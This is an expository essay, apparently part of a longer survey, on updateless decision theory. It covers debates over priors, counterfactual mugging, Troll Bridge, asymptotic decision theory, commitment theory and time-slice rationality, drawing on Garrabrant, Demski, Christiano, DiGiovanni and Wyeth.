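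The second axis is the old dispute between causal and evidential reasoning, and the third is whether the agent updates. With two positions on each axis, there are eight combinations. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, for instance, has the agent identify with an algorithm but still update. Garrabrant thought the functional decision theory paper was mostly about the first axis, because most decision theorists had never really considered identifying with an algorithm. He also described a general consensus around MIRI and LessWrong in favor of updatelessness.

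Demski wanted to split the first axis further. He pointed out that you can't change your whole algorithm, so it makes little sense to compare algorithms. An agent might instead compare actions for its one body, actions for all its instances at once, or policies. The last two differ in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if you would take it alone on seeing it full. The predictor is responding to a policy, so someone who compares only actions can easily conclude that the problem makes no sense. Demski recalled that this confusion was once common on LessWrong.

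Carlsmith then asked for a case that distinguishes an agent that compares policies but updates from one that is updateless, and Demski offered counterfactual mugging. Both agents compare the policy of paying on tails with the policy of refusing, but after tails the updating agent gives tails a probability of 1, while the updateless agent keeps it at one half. The third axis is therefore which probabilities the agent uses in the sum.

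Demski regarded only the first axis as more or less settled. He said nearly everyone who had thought about it much agreed that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you, but reasonable people still disagreed about the other two axes. One commenter on the exchange doubted even the first. The commenter could not believe that any objective fact links your decision to someone else's, and thought such links exist only in how you model other people.

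### Why the ideal can mislead

Garrabrant said he partly believed that "updateless-algorithm EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner". In the same message he called all three axes tools for getting approximately the right answer without being an ideal reasoner, and warned that naively pretending to be one leads to catastrophe. He did not consider the tools mere hacks, since falling short of the ideal is part of being an embedded agent, which belongs to the world it reasons about.

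The danger is easiest to see on the second axis. An ideal Bayesian already knows its own inclinations, so its action gives it no further evidence about what shaped them, and causal and evidential reasoning recommend the same actions. Garrabrant said that evidential theory is obviously correct as philosophy, and that causal theory is uglier but gives the same answers in ideal conditions. But no real agent has ideal beliefs, and he thought causal theory was closer to having a structure that can handle flawed ones.

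In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski sketches a problem for evidential agents called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally takes a random action, so that it learns what its untried actions do. It wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of this random step. A deliberate crossing is safe. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then never cross deliberately, so any crossing would be random, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this much about a statement can prove the statement. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is fatal and stays where it is, even if it started out believing that deliberate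 crossings were safe.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, also from 2021, Demski defended evidential reasoning by arguing that he could construct a set of bets that is certain to take money from any agent whose expectations about what an action would lead to differ from its expectations given that it takes the action. He still thought that evidential agents do "silly things" at the bridge, although he saw possible ways out.

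On the third axis, the trouble is that a real reasoner lacks the kind of prior an ideal one has. An ideal reasoner starts with a probability for every fully detailed way the world could be and already knows everything that follows from its assumptions, so it can go back to those probabilities, as UDT requires. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment has to rely on models that fit within that environment. Its early beliefs leave out most of the possibilities it will later think of, and they contradict one another in places because the agent has not yet worked out what they imply. In the exchange, Demski asked which prior an updateless agent should use, and then whether realistic agents have a prior at all or just "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states".

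A faster computer would improve the agent's early beliefs but wouldn't remove the limit, because the agent would still be part of the world it has to model and would still have later thoughts that its earlier self could not foresee. An engineer who can't compute an orbit exactly can still say what the estimate is meant to approximate and how far off it is. But nobody has yet said which of an agent's successive, half-worked-out belief states UDT is supposed to approximate.

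The difficulty comes up even in an ordinary case that Beckstead raised in the exchange. How many extra votes should you count on for your candidate when you decide to vote, given that some other people think as you do? Demski would start from how strongly your decision correlates with theirs. He would then ask how much that correlation changes if you forget "some" of what you know, and he said that it usually goes up a lot. He called this ad hoc updatelessness. He had no rule for how much to forget. (In practice he thought it would rarely matter, because people whose vote turns on decision theory are a very small group.)

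### Scott's Paradox

Ben Pace, of LessWrong, asked whether "ideal embedded reasoner" was a wrong concept. Garrabrant replied that it depended on one's standard for "ideal". He doubted that anyone would find a theory of embedded reasoning nearly as ideal as Bayesianism or Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every computable world and favors the simpler ones, but no computer can carry it out.

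Demski was more hopeful. A logical inductor is ideal in the sense that theorems guarantee certain kinds of rational behavior, and embedded in the sense that a large but finite computer could run it. He thought this could be extended. True ideal rationality, he said, should be able to give sound advice to embedded agents, and existing concepts of rationality are very far from that. Garrabrant held both that updateless evidential theory is right for ideal agents and that following it can go badly for a real agent. Demski called this pair of views "Scott's Paradox" and expected it to dissolve as the concepts improve.

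If Demski is right about what an ideal is for, the first half of Garrabrant's view gives UDT less support than it seems to. A theory that is correct only for agents with a complete and coherent prior gives little guidance for agents who can't have one. The better ideal might be updateless in some revised sense, or not updateless at all. So updatelessness could be doomed, a view Demski called reasonable a few lines later.

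In later comments on LessWrong, Garrabrant wrote that he saw a conflict between Bayesian updating and reflective stability (his term for what this literature also calls reflective consistency), and that he was choosing stability, although giving up updating makes things messy, especially where mathematics is concerned. He also gave up expected utility. Expected utility theory depends on an axiom called independence: if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The usual argument is that you can ignore C once the coin has ruled it out. An updateless agent doesn't ignore it, so Garrabrant saw no good reason for such an agent to obey the axiom. It might, for example, strictly prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either of them for certain, as a couple with opposed wishes might. Standard UDT maximizes expected utility, so Garrabrant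 was keeping updatelessness and questioning another part of the theory. He did not say that updatelessness was doomed, but he also said that he didn't think anyone had a coherent proposal yet.

Demski also moved away from the pessimistic view. By 2024 he was defending an open-minded form of updatelessness, in which the agent may revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities.

### Handing over to a smarter self

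The worry about real reasoners goes back to Garrabrant's work of 2016 and 2017, just after he and his colleagues had developed the logical inductor. Researchers used "son of CDT" for whatever a causal decision theorist would turn itself into if it could, and "son of X" for the general case. In 2016 Garrabrant complained that such agents are opaque. To predict one, you have to work out what X will choose to become, which you probably understand much less well than X itself. He also found them unmotivated, since if you had a good reason to like son of X, you would probably have given it a better name.

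He then argued that an agent that is updateless about mathematics is a "son of" agent too. Choosing a policy is itself a computation, so the agent can't set aside the results of every computation while it chooses. It can instead choose within a small, fixed amount of computing time, as in Demski's policy selection. But a policy that covers every possible result of the harder computations amounts to a program that runs them and then acts. So a severely limited agent is choosing which program to run once it has more resources, which is what "son of" originally meant. It seemed to follow that any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself ends up updateless.

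The following year, Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed what happens to an agent that decides with a logical inductor's latest beliefs and has no such arrangement. The agent takes either 5 or 10 points. There is also a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to 100 points, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

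*A* + 100 × *b* × Q(*A* = 5 | *b* = 0),

where *A* is the number of points taken, *b* is the bit and Q gives the predictor's probabilities. An agent that always takes the 10 scores 10. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 scores 5 half the time and, with an accurate predictor, 110 the other half, for an average of 57.5. The inductor-based agent converges to taking the 10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, it has no control over what it would have done at 0, and when the bit is 0, the prediction earns it nothing.

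Garrabrant thought this happens all the time in ordinary life. Someone who doesn't have a secret may still refuse to answer a question, even if it hurts her socially, so that her silence would give nothing away if she did have one. Poker is largely about this. An agent that hasn't learned the bit yet would also want to commit itself to taking the 5 when the bit is 0, so it is reflectively unstable. UDT solves the problem at once if it has an ordinary Bayesian prior over the bit, but Garrabrant did not know how to combine UDT with a logical inductor, which has no such prior.

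Later in 2017 he described the difficulty as one of delegation. In the simple models where UDT is well defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only things like how a coin landed, so it never gets smarter. It can write a complete table at the start of what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the table without thinking. If an agent is still learning mathematics, its later selves are smarter than its early self, which can't write down a response to every mathematical fact that might turn up. The early self therefore has to hand over control to a complicated program it doesn't understand.

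Garrabrant placed this among the problems of robust delegation, which concern how a limited agent, usually a human, can direct a more powerful one, usually an AI, without losing control of it. He argued that reflective stability requires an agent's earlier and later selves to always want the same things, which is possible only if a single center of control governs the agent throughout. This center has to be simple enough for the earlier self to follow, and the later self, however powerful, has to keep working for it.

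This makes the 2016 conclusion look less reassuring. An agent that can rewrite itself may well become updateless in the sense that it runs a program its earlier self chose. Whether that program is any good depends on how well the earlier self could judge programs more capable than itself, and nobody had a theory of how it should do that. Garrabrant still regarded updatelessness as more or less the only known way to build a reflectively stable agent, and he listed logical updatelessness among the central open problems of decision theory.

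### Asymptotic decision theory

One response is to give up on counterfactual mugging and keep only the cases where an updateless agent profits in its own situation. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski gives asymptotic decision theory, which builds on logical inductors, as an example of a theory that secures only these all-upside gains.

An agent of this kind has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of "embedders", which are models of the decision problem that give a payoff for any strategy the agent plugs in. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent first applies a reality filter, which keeps only the embedders that predict the agent's actual payoff when it plugs itself in. It then picks the remaining embedder that predicts the highest score for any strategy, and copies that strategy. If the real payoff is lower than predicted, that embedder is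 less likely to pass the filter next time.

This is enough to solve Agent Simulates Predictor, Drescher's problem with the weak predictor. A standard agent built on a logical inductor learns to fail when it plays the game repeatedly. At rare, random times, it tries taking both boxes. The predictor can't foresee these trials, so they don't affect what she puts in the box, and the agent learns that two boxes always bring $1,000 more than one. It takes both boxes more and more often until the predictor expects it to, and from then on it gets $1,000 a round. The asymptotic agent instead plugs the strategy "always take one box" into its embedder, finds that the predictor responds with $1,000,000, and copies the strategy.

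It does not pay in counterfactual mugging, presumably because an embedder that matches what really happens after tails shows paying only as a loss.

The theory has problems even with the easier cases. Its optimism works only with a finite list of embedders. With an infinite list, the agent might face a button that gives it an electric shock every time it presses. Under one embedder, endless rewards begin after the first shock, under another they begin after the second, and so on. There is therefore always an embedder that fits the past shocks and favors pressing again. The theory also treats each choice separately and has no natural way to handle a sequence of them.

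Another objection concerns the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that two asymptotic agents would crash. Each would adopt an embedder in which the opponent sees it driving straight and swerves, and this embedder would pass the filter. The improved writeup disputes this. After repeated crashes, the filter would reject the embedder because it kept wrongly predicting that the opponent would swerve. The remaining embedders in the example recommend swerving.

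But the improved writeup also withdraws the original paper's theorem that the theory's method of choosing does at least as well as every strategy on its list. In the counterexample, you may take one of two boxes. Omega predicts which box a follower of your decision theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which is worth $10 to you. Followers of your theory expect to find no money either way, so they take the shiny box. Followers of other theories work this out, take the plain box, and get $1,000. Anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem counts as fair by the original paper's definition. The writeup proposes a stricter definition of fairness and leaves a weaker version of the theorem as an open conjecture.

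### What giving up the rest would cost

An agent that secures only the all-upside gains does badly in games like Garrabrant's with the hidden bit, so it will rewrite itself beforehand if it can. Its designers will then have to predict the behavior of a "son of" agent that they understand less well than the one they started with. Garrabrant gave this as a reason to take the hidden bit seriously, because he thought reflective instability was an especially bad sign for whether anyone could understand what a decision theory will produce.

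Demski was willing to consider accepting that drawback, because he saw no clear line between too much updatelessness and too little. For example, if Omega's offer depends on whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many shortcuts for testing primes the agent may use before it decides.

A smaller concession may be enough. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, mostly a writeup of a discussion with Demski, argues that reflective consistency demands less than it first appears to. Suppose Omega will pay $2 if a bit comes up 1, provided that you would hand over $1 if it came up 0. Before that, you may look at a second bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches the first 75% of the time. If you ignore the second bit and always pay when asked, you can expect

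0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If you look, and adopt the policy of paying only when the second bit is 1, you can expect

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking first is better, and a reflectively consistent agent will want to look. The writeup generalizes this into a version of Good's theorem on free evidence, with policies instead of actions. An agent should update on everything that stays the same in the alternative the predictor imagines, and be updateless only about what the predictor varies. If the second bit also differs in Omega's alternative world, looking first no longer helps, and the agent should settle its policy before it looks. The agent therefore has to know which facts Omega will hold fixed.

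## Christiano: a dispute about what decision theory is for

Garrabrant and Demski ask whether a real agent could be updateless and still do well. Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI with human interests, thinks much of the argument about updatelessness is instead about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". When Robert Wiblin asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast why philosophers had shown so little interest in theories like UDT, Christiano said that philosophers and the LessWrong community mostly differ on these two points.

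Christiano first objected to placing the theories on a spectrum from causal through evidential to updateless. Like Garrabrant, he treated updating as a separate axis. He saw no clean split between philosophers and LessWrong on causal versus evidential reasoning. Causal decision theory is the majority view in philosophy, though not by an overwhelming margin, and LessWrong is divided too. For example, he described Yudkowsky's view as causal, although Yudkowsky accepts updatelessness. The two communities do disagree about updating, but he thought this disagreement was largely semantic.

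Christiano's test is to ask what kind of machine to build. A causal decision theorist would not recommend building a machine that follows causal decision theory, for the same reason that an updateful agent would edit its own code before Omega's game. He said that when the question is this specific, everyone "kind of agrees" that the machine should be "more in the updateless regime". He thought most causal decision theorists would also say that they themselves should stop doing what they call the right thing, if they had the power to. The only remaining dispute is whether to call paying "right".

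Christiano admitted that philosophers don't think much about what to build, so he was partly predicting what they would say if pressed. A little evidence for his prediction comes from a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A skeptic of updateless theories, who was sympathetic to causal decision theory, agreed that nobody should build AI systems that consistently act on causal decision theory. The skeptic knew a few others who felt the same way, but warned that this was a small sample. The skeptic also distinguished a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a decision rational, from a decision procedure, the method an agent follows. Someone can accept the causal criterion and still recommend a procedure that often violates it.

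Another participant replied that the question is the same for brains and machines. Moving a way of deciding from a brain to a computer shouldn't change whether it works correctly, just as handing a sum to a calculator doesn't change the rules of arithmetic. If brain emulation arrived tomorrow, a causal decision theorist could face an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. She and the copy would betray each other. This example shows that decision theories can give people conflicting advice, but the conflict is between causal and evidential reasoning, while Christiano's claim was about updating.

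Philosophers may also have other reasons for avoiding these theories. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, has said that nobody has written them up as precisely as causal and evidential decision theory, and that she isn't sure there is a genuine competitor to those two.

### Counting what others expected

Christiano does use UDT himself. His rule of thumb, he told Wiblin, is to consider both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that you would make it. Suppose a friend has told you a secret and some good would come of repeating it. If people had known you to repeat secrets in such cases, your friend wouldn't have told you, and that loss counts against repeating it now.

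In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) explained why he expects this to work. A decision can't change what people already thought. But they base their expectations on things like their past dealings with you and with people like you, your reputation, their reasoning about what you might do, and their reading of your character. Nearly all of these give you some reason to behave well. For example, your decision affects your future reputation and is correlated with the decisions of people who resemble you. If these influences together account for everything others expect of you, then pretending that your decision causes their expectations leads to about the same choice as weighing these reasons. He noted that some of the reasons count only because he uses UDT instead of causal decision theory.

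Christiano argued that the rule mostly holds even when nobody is likely to find out. Suppose Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob behaving badly, instead of 50%. To deter him equally well, she has to make the penalty ten times as large when she does catch him. She also has a tenth as much evidence about how people behave in such cases, so each instance she catches affects her opinion more. The incentive to behave well therefore doesn't fall in proportion to the chance of discovery.

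The rule has limits. If Christiano and a friend were each trying to think of the same number from 1 to 20, he wouldn't pick 17 in the belief that his choice makes the friend expect 17. He also wouldn't bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being vindictive guarantees peace. For cases like these he referred readers to UDT combined with "a reasonable account of logical uncertainty", which nobody had then and Demski still lacked years later. In a comment six years after writing the essay, he still broadly endorsed it but was more hesitant about retaliation and less sure about the whole subject.

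### Updating as a change in what one cares about

Christiano has also argued that an evidential reasoner who updates before deciding counts the evidence twice. Suppose the reasoner gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time then outputs "true". Someone offers the reasoner a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The reasoner should be 99% confident that the statement is true, so this is a bad bet.

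Now suppose that the universe is large enough to contain *N* copies of him facing the same bet, and that he cares about their total winnings. If he updates first, his confidence rises to 99%. He then considers everyone whose decision matches his, meaning every copy whose calculator also reported "true". There are 0.99*N* of them if the statement is true and 0.01*N* if it is false. Accepting the bet appears to be worth

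0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ $0.88*N*,

so he accepts. If he uses his prior of 50% instead, the value is

0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5*N*,

and he refuses, as he should. Counting the copies already does the work of updating. Christiano concluded that for an evidential agent, updating describes part of the expected utility calculation and is not a step to carry out beforehand. The agent should use its prior to compare the decisions that an agent with its nature and observations could make.

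This argument assumes an agent that cares equally about all its copies. Many people don't, and in 2022 Christiano argued that this difference in values explains most of the remaining disagreement. His example was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The big box holds $10,000 if the predictor expects you to leave the small box whatever you see, and nothing otherwise. You see that the big box is empty. Evidential and causal reasoners both take the $1,000, but UDT recommends leaving it.

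Christiano compared the person looking at the empty box to a creature whose goals change every midnight. It wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. On Monday it would prevent the change if it could. But pursuing joy on Tuesday isn't irrational, and the creature then has no special reason to resume Monday's projects.

Christiano thinks that learning something changes what people care about. Suppose at 7 a.m. there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. At 7, he has no preference between stubbing his toe in the world with the bell and stubbing it in the silent one. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he strongly prefers that the version of him in the silent world stub his toe. One could reply that he has always cared about himself and has now learned which world is real. To avoid this reply, he gives a second example in which both versions are real. Someone copies him at 7 and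 sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Before the copying, he cares about both copies. After the bell rings, the one who hears it cares mainly about himself. One could still reply that he was always uncertain which copy was "really" him, but Christiano doubts that there is any such fact and regards the rest as a dispute about words.

On this account, a selfish person who sees the empty box stops caring about the versions of herself who might have seen a full one. Seeing the box caused this change, so she could have avoided the conflict by closing her eyes. She would have wanted to bind herself beforehand, as in the self-modification argument, but Christiano gives that argument little weight once she has looked. He wrote that he didn't think there was "much of a reflective-stability-based argument" for leaving the small box. He also no longer found updating plausible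 as a basic principle of decision theory, and felt "tentatively comfortable using UDT". He is therefore more favorable to UDT than Demski was in 2021, but he rejects much of the case that others make for it.

He has another reason for caring about worlds that his observations seem to exclude. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can read your intentions finds you dying in the desert and takes you to the city only if he expects you to pay him once you arrive. Christiano told Wiblin that when he stands at the cash machine, he might be deciding whether to take the money out, or he might be "inside the head of someone reasoning about me". An altruist who takes this seriously may leave the small box even when the big one looks empty, because a real person outside the predictor's head might get $10,000 as a result. Someone who fully accepted this reasoning would never rule out any observation,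 and the causal, evidential and updateless theories would all agree, but Christiano accepts it only in part.

A reader asked Christiano whether, given the technology, he would alter his brain so that his future copies kept caring about one another. He said he would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies even after learning which one he was, but he saw no particular reason to undo changes in his values that had already happened. Another reader doubted that all the copies would gain from this. The reader thought much of the benefit comes from one-way transfers, in which versions of you with good chances to help give to versions with good chances to be helped. Some versions predictably lose, so whether the arrangement is worth making depends on how much weight each version gets.

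### Commitment without rationality

A July 2026 proposal took up Christiano's suggestion, arguing that LessWrong's researchers were wrong to think of their subject as decision theory and should call it commitment theory. Suppose Omega threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay him $100. He loses a little by making the threat, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself not to pay if you get the chance beforehand. The proposal extends this to a "great commitment", in which you bind yourself now to do whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to do earlier. This gives the same advice as functional decision theory, but doesn't require anyone to call the resulting acts rational.

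The author tested this on a version of Bomb, the philosopher William MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. Omega put a live bomb in the left box if he predicted you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You see the bomb. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because in advance that policy carries a tiny chance of death, while the other almost guarantees hours of cleaning. MacAskill considers this a refutation. A commitment theorist can grant that the act is terrible for the person who does it, and describe it as honoring a good gamble that their earlier self took.

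*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* has a simpler case, which resembles Parfit's story of the robber and the drug but ends badly. Joe takes a pill that visibly makes him ignore all threats. The pill protects him from his neighbor Tom, who always carries out his threats, until a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten to blow them both up. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die.

Under commitment theory, we can say that Joe was sensible to take the pill and foolish to ignore the threat. This makes the theory easier to believe than the claim that he acted rationally at the end. But Joe had a pill, whereas someone who makes the great commitment has only a resolution. The proposal's author thinks such a resolution can change a person deeply enough, and compares it to telling yourself to get up early. The author concedes that whether anyone could keep it in front of a live bomb is an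 empirical question. The author doesn't ultimately accept the new framing either, and expects anyone who tries to justify taking the left box to run into metaphysical questions about what is real.

### Decisions that belong to a moment

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that a resolution does this by itself. He adopts Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you at one time and you at a later time as separate decision-makers. They mostly share values but have different evidence, and there is no privileged point of view on which they must agree. The earlier one affects what is rational for the later one only in the way that any other agent it needs to coordinate with might. Together they may end up worse off, by their shared values, than if they had followed some other sequence of actions. DiGiovanni doesn't count this as a failure of rationality,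 because neither of them chose the whole sequence.

The earlier self can still bind the later one, and should do so when it's worthwhile. But intending that your later self will leave the small box doesn't bind it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni answers the objection that people keep resolutions all the time by arguing that other motives support everyday resolutions. Once you have worked up the will to go to the gym, going home feels like a waste, and if you have promised to keep a secret, you would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up to leave the money, seeing it in front of him, and then feeling worse about taking it.

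Carlsmith had raised a problem for views like this. In the desert, he would gladly rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he later failed to pay the driver, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. You are already safe, so she has no reason to do it. DiGiovanni thinks your later self is in the same position.

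A defender of UDT will say that the later self chooses a policy, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it makes the most money only according to a prior that is uncertain what the box contains, and the later self is not uncertain. Insisting on the prior at that point assumes that updatelessness is correct. This seems right as far as it goes, but the two sides have little common ground for argument, because DiGiovanni measures success from the viewpoint of the agent making the decision and a defender of UDT measures it by the prior.

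Demski has tried to justify the wider view. In *Coherent Care*, he argues against the idea that UDT and its rivals simply answer different questions, one about policies and the other about acts. He points out that an agent is many decisions held together by shared purposes, much as an animal's organs work together, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. He also thinks a theory should be tested by putting an agent that follows it into a problem and seeing how it does. The test is fair only if the agent is given beliefs that match what happens when an agent like it is in that problem. UDT comes out best on one way of making this requirement precise.

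DiGiovanni could reply that this test averages over outcomes that the deciding agent has already ruled out. Demski allows for that reply. He describes a second way to define matching beliefs that favors agents that update, and he accepts that an agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if it wants its utility "in the real world, not some other one". He would treat the coin's outcome as part of such an agent's uncertainty about what it values. This is close to Christiano's view that paying depends on whether you still care about the other branch. DiGiovanni's case for refusing is different, because the agent's earlier and later selves can have exactly the same values.

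### The prior survives the change of words

These views are all answers to the charge that paying Omega is irrational. If Christiano is right, someone who pays may care about more worlds than someone who refuses. On the commitment reading, the payer is honoring a good arrangement, and DiGiovanni can say that an agent bound to pay has no decision left to make. None of these answers depends on showing that handing over $100 is best for a person who knows the coin landed tails.

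Someone who builds a machine still has to choose how it will make decisions. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* defends a simple form of the deflation, in which the right answer depends on when you ask. You should take both boxes in the moment, but commit to taking one if you can do so beforehand. A reader replied by imagining the design of an AI to maximize some quantity and asked, "What program should we select?" Even if everyone agrees not to select causal decision theory, they may not agree on UDT. Another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion noted that a causal decision theorist who designs a successor gets "son of CDT", which is a different program.

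If the builder does choose UDT, the program needs a prior, and the decision problem doesn't supply one. Demski calls this "a real cost", which causal and evidential agents avoid by working from their current beliefs. He thinks it is small for an agent designed with a prior from the start and large for one whose basic concepts change as it learns.

Renaming the theory doesn't remove the drawback that its advice depends on the agent's earlier probabilities. The great commitment requires you to do what it would have been good to have committed to, and leaves the exact meaning of "good" to be worked out later. In Bomb, whether it was good to commit to the left box depends on how often the earlier self thought Omega makes mistakes. At one in a trillion trillion, the commitment may be a reasonable gamble, but at one in a hundred it would be a terrible one. If updatelessness means caring about other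 worlds, the agent needs to know how much to care about each, and in Christiano's examples it weights them by the probabilities it had before it looked.

If you think a predictor might be imagining you, you also need a prior over which predictor it is. One reader of Christiano's 2022 argument described a second predictor, who fills a box with $10,000 only for people who would take the $1,000 in the original game. If that predictor is the one imagining you, you help the real person outside by taking the $1,000. You can't learn how likely each predictor is by looking at the boxes.

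A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests becoming updateless with respect to the prior you have when you modify yourself. DiGiovanni could accept this, since a real earlier self would make the commitment. But this agent, like any that modifies itself, keeps everything it learned before that moment, including any mistakes. DiGiovanni agrees that it can be reasonable to convince yourself of updatelessness in advance. He objects to extending the argument to cases where no earlier self existed who could have wanted the commitment, such as reasoning about whether you would exist at all.

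The calculator bet left a similar question open. A reader who had followed Christiano's argument against updating asked whether it also ruled out changing one's beliefs after learning more mathematics or thinking of new hypotheses.

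## Which prior should an updateless agent use?

An agent that never revises the probabilities it acts on needs to start with good ones. The starting point matters much less for an agent that updates. Suppose Ann and Ben are watching someone toss a coin that is either fair or weighted to land tails 90% of the time. Ann starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is fair, and Ben starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is weighted. They see ten heads and ten tails. That result is about 27,350 times as likely with a fair coin as with the weighted one, so they both multiply their odds on a fair coin by that number. Ben now gives about 276 to 1 that the coin is fair, Ann gives about 2.7 million to 1, and they would make almost all the same bets.

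General results of this kind are called merger of opinion. As Sterkenburg and de Heide summarize them, the choice of prior doesn't matter too much to an agent that keeps updating on data, provided (roughly) that it didn't rule out the truth at the start. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) warns against relying on this too much, because small inaccuracies in a statistical model can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from it. So a bad prior can hurt an updateful agent too, but more evidence usually helps.

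Now let Omega make Ann and Ben its usual offer. If *p* is the prior probability of heads, paying is better than refusing when

*p* × $10,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100 > 0,

which is where the threshold of 1/101 comes from. Suppose Ann's prior gives heads 1/2 and Ben's gives it 1/200. Paying is worth $4,950 to Ann. To Ben it is worth

(1/200) × $10,000 − (199/200) × $100 = −$49.50.

Ann and Ben both see the coin land tails. If they updated, they would agree that heads is now ruled out. As UDT agents, they still act on their different priors, so Ann pays and Ben refuses. If Ben's prior of 1/200 was a mistake, he keeps acting on it even after seeing the coin land.

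An updateless agent can still make some use of evidence about the coin. Suppose Omega publishes a record of its past tosses, which would be the same whichever way today's coin lands. Ben can adopt the policy "Pay if about half the past tosses were heads". The policy's value then depends on the probability his prior gives to heads together with such a record, compared with tails together with the same record, and that comparison may well favor paying. But his prior also determines how much such a record proves and how far to trust Omega's word, which is all that Nesov's player has. Once the agent has used the evidence that the two branches share, its decision depends on a prior probability that no observation can correct.

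The prior is easy to overlook because whoever states the puzzle supplies it. Demski points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that the story usually begins with the coin already on tails, and that the theorist works backwards to a 50-50 prior before applying UDT. He describes studying this step as one way to state the main point of his essay. People who tell such stories often add that Omega has played this game for years and never made a wrong prediction. Demski gives this detail some weight because it bears on how the agent could have acquired the right prior.

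Wei Dai doubted that the problem was special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might start out fairly sure that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems. Demski agreed that the point was important but thought UDT "has it significantly worse". An updateful agent's hypotheses about gods also imply what it should expect to see, so evidence can count against them. A preference for simple hypotheses usually gives the remaining ones little weight, and a trainer can correct the agent's estimates of what is valuable. None of this lowers the weight that an updateless agent gives to an imaginary world whose inhabitants will reward it for how it behaves in ours.

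### The agent's own prior

The obvious candidate is the prior the agent started with, which is also the one that makes UDT look reflectively consistent. But it is hard to say when the agent started.

After a week of talking to updateless decision theorists, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that they disagreed about how far back an agent should go for its prior. On the strongest view, which he thought might be the original one, the agent should go back to before it existed, since someone may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it had observed nothing, so its prior could contain only what pure reason can establish. Wyeth thought it unclear which priors, short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe, would be safe to use this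 way.

The agent could instead use the beliefs it had shortly after its creation, when it knew the basic facts about our universe. Wyeth argues that it couldn't simply make all its commitments then, because no real agent can think through every possible commitment in its first moments. It has to work them out later and act as if it had made them earlier, though by then it knows a great deal that it isn't supposed to use. If the early beliefs include beliefs about mathematics, as in Dai's version, the agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it once got some mathematics wrong. Wyeth rejects this design, writing "I just would not build a robot that way".

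*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that paying Omega is something like cooperating with one's past self, but this leaves open which past self, and so which prior. A woman of forty had different beliefs at five, twenty and thirty-nine. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski asked both which prior to use and how much information to include. He also raised the possibility that real agents have no prior at all, in which case there is nothing definite to go back to. Even statisticians have difficulty writing out a prior. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, it is often hard to pin down your beliefs about, say, how likely extreme values are, and hard to turn them into a probability distribution. Many people settle for whatever makes the mathematics manageable.

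Wyeth saw two possible solutions. One is a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become smart, though Wyeth didn't know how to construct it. Alternatively, designers could build an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows and let it choose its own policies, which makes it a "son of EDT". This specifies the prior as the agent's beliefs at the moment it rewrites itself, and lets the agent use whatever mathematics it has worked out by then.

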